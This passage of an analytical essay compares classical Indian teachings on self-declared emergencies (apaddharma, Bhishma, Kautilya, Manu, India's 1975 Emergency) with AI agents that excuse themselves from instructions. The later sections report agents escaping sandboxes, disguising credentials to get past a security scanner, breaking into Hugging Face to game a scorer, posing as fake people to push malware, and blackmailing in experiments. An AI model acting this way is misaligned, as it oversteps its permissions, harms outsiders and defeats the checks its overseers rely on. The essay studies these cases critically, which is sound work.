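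Ashvatthaman's complaint that the other side began it is weaker, because he leaves out the killing of Abhimanyu, Arjuna's young son, whom several of Duryodhana's warriors surrounded and killed together. Köhler counts this among the worst violations of dharma in the epic and notes that Kripa took part. Of the five attacks Ashvatthaman lists, only the one on Bhishma came before Abhimanyu's death. Each side could therefore cite an earlier wrong to justify its next one.

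The victors' five breaches still differ from the raid. Each removed a dangerous opponent while the war was undecided or, in Duryodhana's case, decided it. The raid came after the war was lost and killed far more people. But this is a weak defence of the killing of Bhurishravas, who had lost an arm and was fasting when Satyaki beheaded him. He was as helpless as anyone asleep in the camp, and by then killing him did nothing to save Satyaki.

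The victors also suffered for their own breaches of the laws of war. The Lieber Institute's *Laws of Yesterday's Wars Symposium* (2023) suggests that the results of these breaches, along with the heroes' rationalisations, may be the most important material on the laws of war in the epic. The trick that killed Drona gave Ashvatthaman his main reason for the raid, in which he killed Draupadi's sons. On this reading, the acts that Krishna defended as necessary can win the war and still count in the epic as wrongs for which the Pandavas suffered.

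Kripa's later career is harder to explain. He argued against the raid and then helped to carry it out, and he tells Dhritarashtra and Gandhari that after such an evil the three of them cannot stay (11.10.16). Yet the victors do not punish him. In the version at Bharatadesam, Krishna foretells in the same speech as the curse that Kripa will teach Parikshit the use of weapons, and Kripa later becomes the boy's teacher. Köhler finds this puzzling and calls for more research, but suggests that Kripa, a character similar to Drona, became attached to one or more versions of the epic's story. If so, Kripa may go unpunished more because of how the epic grew than because of any view its composers held about advisers who join in what they have condemned.

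## Kings who declare their own emergencies

Ashvatthaman relied on his own judgment when he decided that he had no choice, and he had only two companions to support him. A king who reaches the same conclusion can act on it with an army and tax collectors, and nobody in the kingdom outranks him. He also collects more money and commands more soldiers when he claims distress, while a Brahmin who claims it usually loses status because he has to trade or accept gifts from people he would rather avoid.

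In the law books, the king also examines other people's claims of emergency, such as that of the man who has missed six meals, but nobody examines the king's own claims in this way.

A royal emergency is also harder to recognise from outside. Bowles points out that a Brahmin in distress takes up another class's work, while a king in distress only does more of his own. Neighbours notice when a Brahmin opens a stall, but they would find it much harder to tell an emergency tax from a greedy one, because both are collected in the same way.

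### Bhishma's case for the treasury

In chapter 128 of Book 12, just before the Apaddharmaparvan begins, Yudhishthira asks what a king should do when his allies are leaving, his treasury is empty, his army is weak, his ministers are corrupt, his secrets are out and a stronger enemy is attacking. This list is more definite than anything in the law books, which barely define distress. Anyone can see an invading army, but only the king and a few officials know what is in the treasury. The king may also have caused some of the trouble. In the next chapter, Yudhishthira adds that the king procrastinates and is too soft on his relatives (12.129.1). Bhishma's advice does not depend on who caused the crisis.

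Bhishma answers reluctantly. He calls this dharma a secret, says that he could not speak of it unless asked, and denies that he values it for its merit (12.128.5-8). Bowles compares it to the secret knowledge that goes with the epic's magical weapons. After the night raid, Ashvatthaman and Arjuna each released such a weapon, but only Arjuna had the discipline to call his back. The comparison suits emergency powers because a king has to know how to give them up. But Bhishma says far more about how to start using them than about how to stop. On stopping, he says only that the king should be kind when the right time comes (12.128.12).

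His main argument is that everything else depends on the treasury, and that the king's power shrinks when it does. The army and dharma both rest on the treasury, and the people rest on dharma (12.128.11, 12.128.35). A king who cannot pay soldiers cannot protect anyone, so he should refill the treasury by any means, like a man getting water out of a desert. Vishvamitra argued similarly that he had to stay alive to practise dharma. The king's version is stronger in one respect, because many people besides him need the order he keeps. It is also more dangerous because, as Bowles notes, distress in the law books concerns an individual's needs, while a king's measures directly affect other people's lives.

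Bhishma supports the argument with two comparisons. The first is that a Brahmin in distress may sacrifice for people he would normally have to refuse and eat food normally forbidden to him, so a king in distress may seize wealth (12.128.20-21). This proves little, because the Brahmin mostly risks his own purity, whereas the king takes other people's property. The second is that woodcutters who want a tree for a sacrificial post have to fell some of the trees around it, and these knock down others as they fall. Bhishma says a king likewise has to kill the men who stand in the way of a great treasury (12.128.40-42). He assumes that the kingdom really needs the treasury, just as the rite needs the post. A king who was lying about the need could use the same comparison to justify killing anyone who said so.

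Bhishma also says that a king who oppresses others for the sake of his treasury incurs no sin (12.128.36). So the king, unlike a Brahmin, has no prospect of penance to give him a reason to hesitate.

Bhishma never says how much the king may take, so a subject could not use the chapter to tell when the king had taken too much. He does say to take it from the better off (12.128.26), but Bowles finds that most of the chapter justifies the policy and very little describes it.

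In chapter 129, Bhishma does ask the king to bear some of the loss. A king facing an honest conqueror should quickly make peace. If the conqueror is wicked, the king should save himself even if he has to abandon his possessions, since he can win them back only if he lives. He should then prepare for war. Surrendering possessions is good evidence of distress, because few kings would do it as a pretence. But Bhishma does not require a king to give up any possessions before taxing others under chapter 128.

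The next chapter leaves open whether a king may be his own authority on dharma. Bhishma says that dharma is what good people properly do and what the heart approves (12.130.18), but the grammar leaves unclear whose heart he means. In a very similar verse in Manu (2.1), the hearts are clearly those of learned and good men. Bowles thinks that the epic's version may refer to the king's own heart. On that reading, a king who wants to fill his empty treasury may himself apply the test that Manu gave to the learned.

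### Bharadvaja's counsel and the king who makes the age

The harshest advice in the collection comes from Bharadvaja, whom Bowles calls Kaninka, in chapter 138. He tells a king to keep his rod of punishment raised. The king should win an enemy's trust, fall on him like a wolf, and weep for him after cutting off his head. He should ruin the enemy's roads and mines and slaughter his people. He should kill even a brother, father or friend who obstructs prosperity, and punish an arrogant teacher (12.138.46-61).

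At the end, Bharadvaja says that his teaching is full of wickedness and that nobody should behave like this. He has explained it because a man needs to know what to use against enemies (12.138.69). Restricting the teaching to enemies does not really limit the king, because he can choose who his enemies are. Bharadvaja has already included the king's family, friends and teachers, the people most likely to tell him that he is exaggerating a crisis.

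Bharadvaja may not be talking about an emergency at all. The king who consults him asks how to gain what he does not have, how to increase it and how to protect it (12.138.5), which are ordinary questions in a manual of statecraft. Only Yudhishthira, in introducing the conversation, mentions bandits and the end of an age. Bowles asks whether war, drought and disputed successions are the normal condition of kingdoms. If they are, a king can truthfully say in almost any year that he is in distress, and the permission almost never lapses. Kautilya writes for the same readers in the Arthashastra, but he attributes the advice about the raised rod to earlier teachers and prefers moderation (1.4).

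In chapter 139, before he tells the story of Vishvamitra, Bhishma says that rain, security, disease and death all have their foundation in the king, and so do the four ages of the world (12.139.9-10). A king could use this to justify almost anything, since any tax would seem reasonable if it held off the worst age. But it also makes the king, unlike the starving Brahmin, answerable for the crisis. A king who believed Bhishma would have to admit, whenever he declared an emergency, that he had failed to prevent it. This might lead an honest king to put off a declaration he ought to make, and a dishonest king could still avoid the admission by blaming bandits or his predecessor.

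### Kautilya's calamities and levies

Kautilya is much more exact. In one chapter of the Arthashastra (4.3) he lists eight great calamities that come from fate: fire, flood, disease, famine, rats, wild animals, snakes and demons. He prescribes a different response to each. Villagers who live beside rivers must move to higher ground in the rainy season and keep planks, bamboo and boats. Against rats, the king releases cats and mongooses. In a famine, the king hands out seed and food, starts public works, shares out provisions, asks allied kings for help or moves his people to a place with a harvest. He may also take extra money from the rich.

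The people who suffer these calamities can confirm all of them except the demons. A king could hardly claim a flood in a village where the fields are dry. Nearly all the measures also require the king to give something up, so he has little to gain by pretending.

The emergency levies are in a different chapter (5.2), and they have a different trigger. The king may raise them when his treasury is empty and he is in difficulty over money, whether or not any of the eight calamities has occurred. Kautilya thus defines the emergencies in which the king has to give much more carefully than the one in which he may take. He does set out who pays:

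- Districts with plenty of grain give a third or a quarter of it.
- If that is not enough, officials may have farmers sow an extra summer crop. They take a quarter of the grain and a sixth of such goods as cotton, wool, silk, medicines, fruit and firewood.
- Traders pay on a scale that runs from 50, for dealers in gold, gems, horses and elephants, down to 5, for sellers of firewood, pots and cooked food. Kautilya gives only the numbers, without a unit.
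- Actors and prostitutes pay half their earnings.
- Keepers of poultry and pigs give half their animals. Keepers of smaller livestock give a sixth, and keepers of cattle, buffaloes, mules, donkeys and camels a tenth.

The king should not ask anything of poorer districts, of people on the frontier, or of those who help build forts, waterworks and roads. He must not take the property of forest tribes or of Brahmins learned in the Veda, though he may buy from them at a good price. Kautilya also says the king may make these demands only once.

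The limit of one demand is the best safeguard in the chapter because it does not depend on whether the king is telling the truth. A king who lies still gets only one levy, and if he wastes it, he has none left for a real invasion. Farmers can also tell if he breaks the limit, because they can remember whether the collector has come before. Kautilya does not say whether the count restarts after twenty years or under a new king, and he names nobody who could refuse a second demand.

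In the next lines, he also suggests a way round it. If the king does not make such demands, the chief collector should ask people for contributions on the pretext of some undertaking. Agents in the scheme give large sums first, and others shame anyone who gives little. Rich people who give gold receive an umbrella, a turban or some other mark of honour.

The next measures are frauds on the credulous. The king may have a shrine set up overnight, as if it had appeared by itself, and live off the fairs and processions it attracts. If a tree in the royal garden flowers out of season, he can announce that a god has arrived. Agents disguised as holy men may stage the appearance of a demon in a tree and collect gold from the townspeople to drive it away. They may also charge people to look at a many-headed snake in a well that has a secret tunnel. If somebody doubts what he sees, the agents drug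 the water he sips in the ritual and tell everyone that a god has cursed him.

Kautilya's list of calamities includes both snakes and demons, so he is teaching the king to fake two of the emergencies that the king is supposed to protect people from. The treatment of the doubter is worse than the fraud, because he is the one person in the crowd who could have exposed it. Towards the end of the chapter, Kautilya says that the king should use such methods only against traitors and the wicked. This comes just after some plots for seizing traitors' property, so he may not mean the limit to cover the shrine and the snake. Even if he does, a fake shrine takes money from whoever visits it, and the king decides who is a traitor.

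Bowles observes that Kautilya and Manu, unlike Bhishma, do not try to explain why such measures count as dharma. This makes Kautilya's levies easier to check, because he gives shares that a farmer can measure, while Bhishma gives reasons that would support a share of any size.

### Manu's quarter

In Buhler's translation of Manu, a Kshatriya king may take up to a fourth of the crops in times of distress without guilt, provided he protects his subjects as well as he can (10.118). In ordinary times, he takes a sixth, an eighth or a twelfth, depending on the crop or the land (7.130). The emergency maximum is therefore one and a half times the usual share for a farmer who normally pays a sixth, and three times the usual share for one who pays a twelfth.

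Manu then says that a king who has protected the Vaishyas with his weapons may collect his lawful tax from them (10.119). The tax is an eighth of the grain and a twentieth of something else, which Buhler takes to be the profits on gold and cattle. Shudras and artisans contribute their labour (10.120). The twentieth looks like an emergency rate, since the usual rate on gold and cattle is a fiftieth. The eighth is harder to explain as an emergency rate, because some farmers pay that much or more in a good year. Manu may have a milder kind of distress in mind here than in the verse about the quarter.

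A farmer can tell whether the collector has taken more than a quarter of his grain and, a year later, whether soldiers came when raiders attacked his village. But he cannot tell whether the king was in distress when he raised the tax, and Manu does not require the king to show him.

### Who could contradict the king

All these writers invoke the king's duty to protect as a restraint on him. Bhishma curses the life of a king in whose kingdom a man sinks for want of a livelihood (12.128.34), and Manu warns that a king who takes his share and does not protect people will go to hell (8.307). People can use this duty to judge a king afterwards, by what he did with the money. They cannot use it to expose a false declaration at the time, because the king gives the same duty as his reason for declaring an emergency.

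Ministers are in the best position to know whether an emergency is real. The treasurer has seen the accounts, and a general knows whether an enemy is nearby. But they owe their posts to the king, who may have them killed for contradicting him if he follows Bharadvaja's advice. Corrupt ministers are also among the signs of distress that Yudhishthira lists, so a king who has declared an emergency can dismiss a minister's denial as a sign of it.

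Learned Brahmins can speak more safely. Bhishma makes reverence for them the one rule that a king must never break, and in chapter 130 he tells the king not to rebuke his priests and teachers, since they are the standard of good and bad conduct. They can say whether dharma permits a levy of a quarter or a half, but their training doesn't equip them to know how much silver is in the vault. They also have little reason to question whether the levy is necessary, because they don't pay it and may live on some of it. Manu and Kautilya both exempt them, and Bhishma says that the king gathers wealth mainly for the good, by whom he means above all learned Brahmins (12.130.3-5).

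The people who pay have good reason to object, but Bhishma tells the king to ignore villagers who gossip about Brahmins in distress. In chapter 140 he also expects ordinary people to misunderstand what a king does at such times. They can still rebel, however. Manu says that a king who foolishly oppresses his kingdom soon loses both it and his life (7.111), and Kautilya ends his chapter on levies by comparing revenue to fruit, which a king should pick only when it is ripe, to avoid provoking revolt.

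Fear of revolt limits how much a king takes but does not make him honest, because people may tolerate a small tax based on a lie and rise against a heavy one that the kingdom needs. Disaffected subjects are also among Yudhishthira's signs of distress (12.129.1), so a king who invents an emergency and taxes his people until they hate him causes a real crisis.

Only a minister who sees the accounts and whom the king would not dare to harm could reliably contradict the king's claim of an emergency. Bhishma nearly describes such a minister when he advises the king to appoint ministers who know the Veda. A Brahmin treasurer would know the accounts and have some protection from the king. He could tell the king that the vault was full, but none of these writers gives him the power to stop the collectors.

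### India's Emergency of 1975-77

In June 1975 the government of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, declared a state of emergency, suspended civil liberties and imprisoned opposition leaders. The record of the Lok Sabha (1975), the lower house of parliament, lists a resolution to approve the proclamation on 22 July, almost four weeks later. Roy (1976), in *Mrs Gandhi keeps them waiting*, reported her as saying that the Emergency would continue as long as she felt the country's unity and stability were at risk, although he had seen no challenge to her in six months. Her supporters used a phrase from Vinoba Bhave, a widely revered follower of Mahatma Gandhi. During a year of silence, Vinoba conveyed the words "anushasan parva" to Vasant Sathe, a visiting Congress politician. The words echo the title of Book 13 of the Mahabharata, the book of instruction. According to Godbole (1990), in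 *Anushasan Parva (Chapter on Discipline)*, Sathe told the country that Vinoba approved of the Emergency as a chapter of discipline. When his silence ended, Vinoba explained that he had meant discipline set by teachers, by which he meant people who belong to no party and want no power, and that a government should only carry it out. In January 1976 he called a meeting of such people. Opposition politicians who met in Bombay that March welcomed the meeting's suggestions, provided that India's democratic federal structure survived, according to the summary of their statement in Indian Liberals' *Meeting of the members of the Congress (O), Jan Sangh, B.L.D* (1976). The Emergency lasted another year, until voters removed Mrs Gandhi in the 1977 election.

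## AI systems that excuse themselves from instructions

Mrs Gandhi's government proclaimed its emergency, so its opponents knew what to object to. But an AI agent, a system that carries out many-step tasks with little supervision, can exempt itself from an instruction and finish the work before anyone finds out. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published accounts of agents that had gone well beyond what their operators wanted. The records show that some had concluded that circumstances excused them. In other cases, the cause is unclear or the agent had no explicit instruction to break.

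### What counts as a self-certified exception by an AI system

An AI system's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it should follow. The system makes a self-certified exception when it recognises that an instruction applies to what it is about to do, judges that the circumstances justify departing from it, and acts without asking the principal. "Recognises" and "judges" here describe what the system writes and does, whether or not it has any experience of recognising or judging.

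A system can also go against its principal's wishes in other ways:

- It misreads the instruction and takes it to permit the act.
- It ignores the instruction or loses track of it, so that the instruction has no effect on what it does.
- It believes that the situation is only a test and that nobody real will suffer.
- It has two conflicting instructions and follows the wrong one.

Clearer wording may keep an AI system from misreading an instruction, and better memory may keep it from forgetting one, but neither will stop a system that understands an instruction and has found a reason to set it aside.

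The main evidence about a system's reasons is its chain of thought, the text that a model produces while it works out what to do, but this evidence is incomplete. AISI tested models for cheating, which it defines as taking actions that are out of scope for the task, and every model tried to cheat. The models often did not reason about it in their chain of thought, and they did not reliably admit it when asked. A system may therefore have registered an instruction even if its chain of thought contains no excuse for not following it, and an excuse that does appear may not be the whole explanation.

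### A model that posted its results in public

OpenAI trained a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods and used it on a limited basis inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a test of the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then posted its results publicly.

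OpenAI quotes no reasoning for this choice, so it is hard to classify. The model may have treated the contest's instructions as the ones that applied. It may have lost track of the instruction about Slack, since OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. It may also have judged that an important result justified an exception, but nothing in the account supports this.

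The sandbox makes an innocent misreading less likely, because the block was a second sign that OpenAI did not want a public post. However, OpenAI says that earlier models gave up on the public submission when they could not find a way out of the sandbox. They seem to have been following the same conflicting instruction, with less persistence. This suggests that the new model was better at carrying out a mistake the older models had also made, and had not formed a new view about when it could disobey.

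OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, so nobody could make the result private again. Six later record-setting entries cite it.

OpenAI's second example is closer to a self-certified exception. While working on a problem, the model found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to retrieve them. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access credential. The model then disguised the credential, and wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

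The model plainly did not misread the block, and it did not hide what it was doing from the user. But telling a user about a breach is different from asking permission, and a user who is away from the screen cannot object in time. OpenAI reports what the model was trying to do, but does not report any argument from the model that the circumstances justified the breach. The model may have treated the scanner as another technical obstacle, like a missing file, and never considered whether it had permission.

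OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from these failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model found that something it had been using was gone, so it looked through its user's other machines and tried and failed to access some machines that belonged to other employees. OpenAI could find no good reason for this.

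By 20 July, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the model's limited internal use since restoring access several weeks earlier. In separate tests earlier that month, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models got round the controls that isolated them from the internet, and compromised parts of its own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The best evidence about the models' reasons comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 logs and more than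 70,000 messages and files.

In a test called ExploitGym, each agent had to attack a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions made clear that an agent should use only one specified weakness and would fail if it used another method. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. The designers had not intended this, and nobody had told the agents.

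Many agents concluded, often correctly, that their task was impossible, and began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. While looking, some discovered that they could leave one another messages through a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board. On 11 July an agent found a way into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Most were trying to learn how the scorer worked.

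The agents that attacked Hugging Face were a small share of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. But more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. Most of the agents that didn't join may have stayed out only because they never found the board.

Several logs fit the definition of a self-certified exception. One agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). Another wrote that the break-in was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The second agent identified the limit, gave two reasons for crossing it and went ahead without asking anyone.

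Neither reason justifies the attack. If a task is impossible, the agent can report that and stop. The other agents had no authority to widen the task. Their example was also poor evidence that the attack was acceptable, because many had the same faulty task and nearly all were copies of a single model, so their agreement added little to the agent's own judgment.

The agents were also wrong about how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not submit these flags because they believed the scorer would check their logs and disqualify anyone who had not used the specified weakness. They had taken this idea from a research paper about the test, and they spent days trying to defeat the check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never set one up. Submitting the flags would still have been cheating,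 but it would have earned a perfect score without any attack on Hugging Face.

The researchers classified the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 were looking for solutions or for records of other attempts. Another agent had directly assigned the work to 25 of them, and 21 wanted to help their peers. An agent could have several motives, and the researchers did not have time to check the classifications closely.

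The 25 assignments are harder to interpret. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained its agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so some may have taken a message on the board as an instruction. An agent that did so was confused about whose instructions to follow, rather than granting itself an exception. But this confusion cannot explain the logs in which an agent acknowledges that the user had not authorised the attack.

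Doubts about right and wrong also appear in the logs, but they rarely changed what an agent did. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and did neither because of the risk, but it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset. A fourth vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the third obeyed. So the agents could consult each other and accept a refusal, but they never asked a human about the break-in itself.

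Wijk and colleagues searched all the logs for agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on. They found between three and six, but none did so. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they could see no way to do it, though they did not look for one. Some reported to the message board instead. The lack of an obvious way to reach a person is OpenAI's responsibility as much as the agents', and it is the easiest part of the problem to fix.

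These findings have limits. The logs were too long for three people to read, so AI agents did much of the analysis, and the researchers found that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were studying. About 7% of the logs contained some records that agents had falsified while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The search for signs that agents knew their behaviour was unintended covered only 10 to 30 logs at a time, so it shows that agents often knew, but not exactly how many did.

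About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was running without its usual filters against hacking. OpenAI maintains in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its product guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. That may be true, but the guardrails would have caught the behaviour from outside, without changing how the agents reasoned. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI concluded the break-in was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

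### The UK institute's unsanctioned actions

AISI found a similar problem in its own tests later that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs across seven models, in which each agent had to solve a security challenge on a simulated computer network. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

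A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions during a long attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities to pressure a volunteer into approving the code. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

This case differs from the break-in at Hugging Face because AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters. It had not thought that models with safety training needed an explicit ban on deceiving strangers. The agents could not excuse themselves from an instruction that nobody gave, but they surely had every reason to think that AISI would forbid deceiving strangers to plant malware.

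In a number of runs, AISI had set up the prompt incorrectly, so the agent believed that every solution lay outside the intended scope. This resembles the impossible targets in ExploitGym. But AISI says the error does not fully explain the behaviour. In some runs, an agent acted this way even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended, so it did not act out of necessity.

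It is also unclear whether the agent knew that it was dealing with real people, and AISI calls the evidence mixed. The institute's technical report contains passages in which the agent considers whether its surroundings are real, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The programmer Simon Willison quotes another piece of its reasoning on his blog. After someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent planned to have a second account defend the code, and timed the post so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". This shows that the agent meant to mislead its readers, but not whether it thought they were real people or part of an exercise, since the same plan would suit a simulated audience.

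Willison (2026) finds the attacks unsurprising, given the open internet connection and missing filters. He has a point about the setup, and AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. But open access explains only how the agent could reach strangers, since other agents had the same access and most runs went as intended.

Sometimes the principal gives the agent false information about where it is. Kelly, writing on the website of the software vendor Waxell, says that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three such incidents. Anthropic's models had been told that they had no internet connection, and they then gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A model that believes it is offline could reasonably take a real company for a simulated one. That would be a factual mistake, and the remedy would be to tell the model the truth.

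A system may also use a false excuse on somebody else. Milli Chronicle (2026) reports, with few details, that one system got round a copyright safeguard by falsely claiming that it needed a video's transcript for accessibility purposes. If the report is accurate, this was ordinary lying, because the system picked an excuse that the gatekeeper was likely to accept and had not persuaded itself that an exception applied.

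### Experiments with pressure and stakes

Incidents show that a behaviour is possible, but they are weak evidence of how common it is or what causes it. Two experiments from 2025 deliberately varied the conditions.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag et al., 2025) tested whether pressure makes agents use forbidden tools. Each agent received a task, a safe tool and a harmful tool, with a clear indication that the harmful one was off limits. The safe tool did not complete the task, and a series of messages then raised the pressure, for instance with a tighter deadline or the threat of financial loss. The test covered about a dozen models and nearly 6,000 scenarios on subjects such as hacking and dangerous chemicals. On average, the models used the harmful tool in about 19% of scenarios without pressure and about 47% with it. Under pressure, the rates ranged from about 10% for OpenAI's o3 to 79% for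 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The rule stayed the same in both conditions while the pressure rose, so the comparison suggests that pressure alone can more than double the rate of violations. But the tools were simulated, and a model that detected this may have behaved differently than it would with real ones. The result also does not show that the models treated the pressure as a justification. They may have given less weight to the rule as messages about deadlines accumulated.

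In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that an executive is about to replace it with another system and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs in one version. Adding explicit instructions not to use personal information as leverage and not to put people in danger reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it.

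In the same study, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs when it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was real, and in under 7% when it wrote that the scenario was a test. It may have behaved better when it suspected a test because it expected someone to grade its conduct. But an agent in a hacking exercise might take the same suspicion as permission to attack anything it can reach. So knowing that a model suspects a test is not enough to predict how it will behave.

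Lynch and colleagues built the scenario to leave few good options and put the compromising facts directly in front of the model, so the 96% figure is weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary office work. Both experiments used models from 2025, while the agents in the July 2026 incidents were newer and more persistent.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic has published a document, which it calls a constitution, on how its Claude models should behave. The January 2026 version lets Claude refuse instructions it believes will cause harm. Claude may raise concerns, suggest an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. It should not deceive its principals, sabotage the work or resist being shut down. If a departure from its instructions seems warranted, it should choose the most cautious one available.

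Anthropic gives several reasons for this caution. Claude often knows little about the wider situation, so it may not know that apparent wrongdoing has an innocent explanation or that other people are already dealing with it. It usually cannot check a claim for itself, take a day to think or talk to a trusted colleague. Someone may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention. Many copies of Claude run at once, so the same error of judgment can happen in thousands of places. Reasoning can also lead to a harmful act even when every step looks plausible.

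One passage addresses almost exactly the situation the ExploitGym agents were in. Anthropic warns that Claude will meet obstacles during long tasks and should watch for motivated reasoning in favour of cheating. Claude should be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, or that an instruction or safeguard does not apply. If it cannot see how to do the task as specified, it may say so.

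OpenAI's equivalent is its *Model Spec*. The December 2025 version ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. A ranking like this should settle many conflicts between instructions, but a model still has to recognise that the text of a public contest is not an instruction from its principal. OpenAI also wants an agent to keep within an agreed scope and limit its side effects. The model may decline to help with something harmful, but it may not adopt goals of its own, and OpenAI specifically rules out acting as an enforcer of law or morality, for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism.

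Neither company has a general emergency clause that frees a model from its instructions, but Anthropic has a narrow one. When someone's life may be at risk, Claude should refer the person to emergency services or give basic safety information, even if the business that runs the product has restricted Claude to other subjects. Anthropic decided in advance what counts as the emergency and what Claude may do about it. The permitted act is hard to abuse, because a false alarm does little more than give someone a telephone number they don't need.

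Anthropic also considers whether Claude should ever report serious wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. It accepts that this could be right in principle once other options have run out, but it tells Claude to rule it out for now. Its reasons are that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could be serious, and society has not set up ways to handle such reports. Anthropic admits that if Claude never acts on its own authority, it will not do so even when that would be right.

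Written rules work only as far as training makes a model follow them. OpenAI had published its *Model Spec* well before July 2026, and its agents attacked Hugging Face anyway.

### The argument for a model's own judgment

*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes the most careful argument for disobedience. In its model, a person gives a robot a series of orders. The person knows what he wants but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it, as people do when they are tired or in a hurry. A perfectly obedient robot carries out every mistake. Another robot treats each order as evidence of what the person wants, combines it with the earlier ones, and acts on its best estimate. If someone has asked for decaffeinated coffee every evening for a year and one night asks for an espresso, this robot might suspect a mistake. The paper shows mathematically that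 such a robot can serve an imperfect person better than an obedient one can, and that it has to disobey sometimes to do so.

The advantage depends on the robot having a good model of the person. If he cares about something the model leaves out, such as a dinner guest's preference for espresso, the robot will overrule a sensible order and be confident that it is helping. Milli and colleagues found that performance can fall badly under this kind of error. They suggest that robots decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

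Trainers teach guide dogs, the familiar example of good disobedience, to refuse a command to step forward when a car is coming. The dog only declines to move, and Anthropic and OpenAI already let their models decline. It is harder to decide whether a model should ever go further and take an action that nobody has authorised. Refusing can also do harm, for instance if an agent stops halfway through repairing a hospital's computers, but the principal can usually see that the work has stopped and take over.

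The argument also assumes that the robot disobeys for the sake of the person who gave the order. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not meet this condition. The user wanted to know whether the agents could exploit a particular weakness, and for many of them the true answer was no. Saying so would have served the user, but they tried to produce a passing score instead, which would have given the user a false answer.

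## Where the views part, for people and for AI systems

In Milli and colleagues' model, a robot that disobeys a person serves him only if it understands what he wants. The Sanskrit writers on distress similarly worried about whether someone who sets a rule aside understands his situation well enough to do so. They disagreed about whether anyone can tell need from desire, whether there is time to ask, whether the person deciding benefits from the decision, who bears the consequences, and whether having to answer for it later restrains anyone. Some of what they say applies to AI systems, but some does not, because software does not starve, can usually send a message, and runs in many copies.

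### What published work takes from dharma

Varshney (2023), a researcher at IBM, makes the fullest attempt to apply dharma to AI in *Decolonial AI Alignment*. He objects that companies train their models on one set of values as though it applied everywhere. He prefers the Hindu distinction between sadharana-dharma, the conduct right for everyone, and vishesha-dharma, the conduct right for a particular person in a particular setting. For example, a soldier can believe in non-violence and still kill enemy soldiers, and a doctor can believe in truthfulness and still lie to spare a patient a shock. Varshney wants developers who build on a model to be free to tune it to its users' values.

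Apaddharma resembles vishesha-dharma, but the soldier's exception under vishesha-dharma lasts as long as he is a soldier, and everyone knows about it beforehand. The starving Brahmin's exception under apaddharma begins and ends with facts that he may be the only one to know. In Varshney's proposal, people settle the context before they deploy the model, so the proposal doesn't support letting a model decide mid-task that its context has changed.

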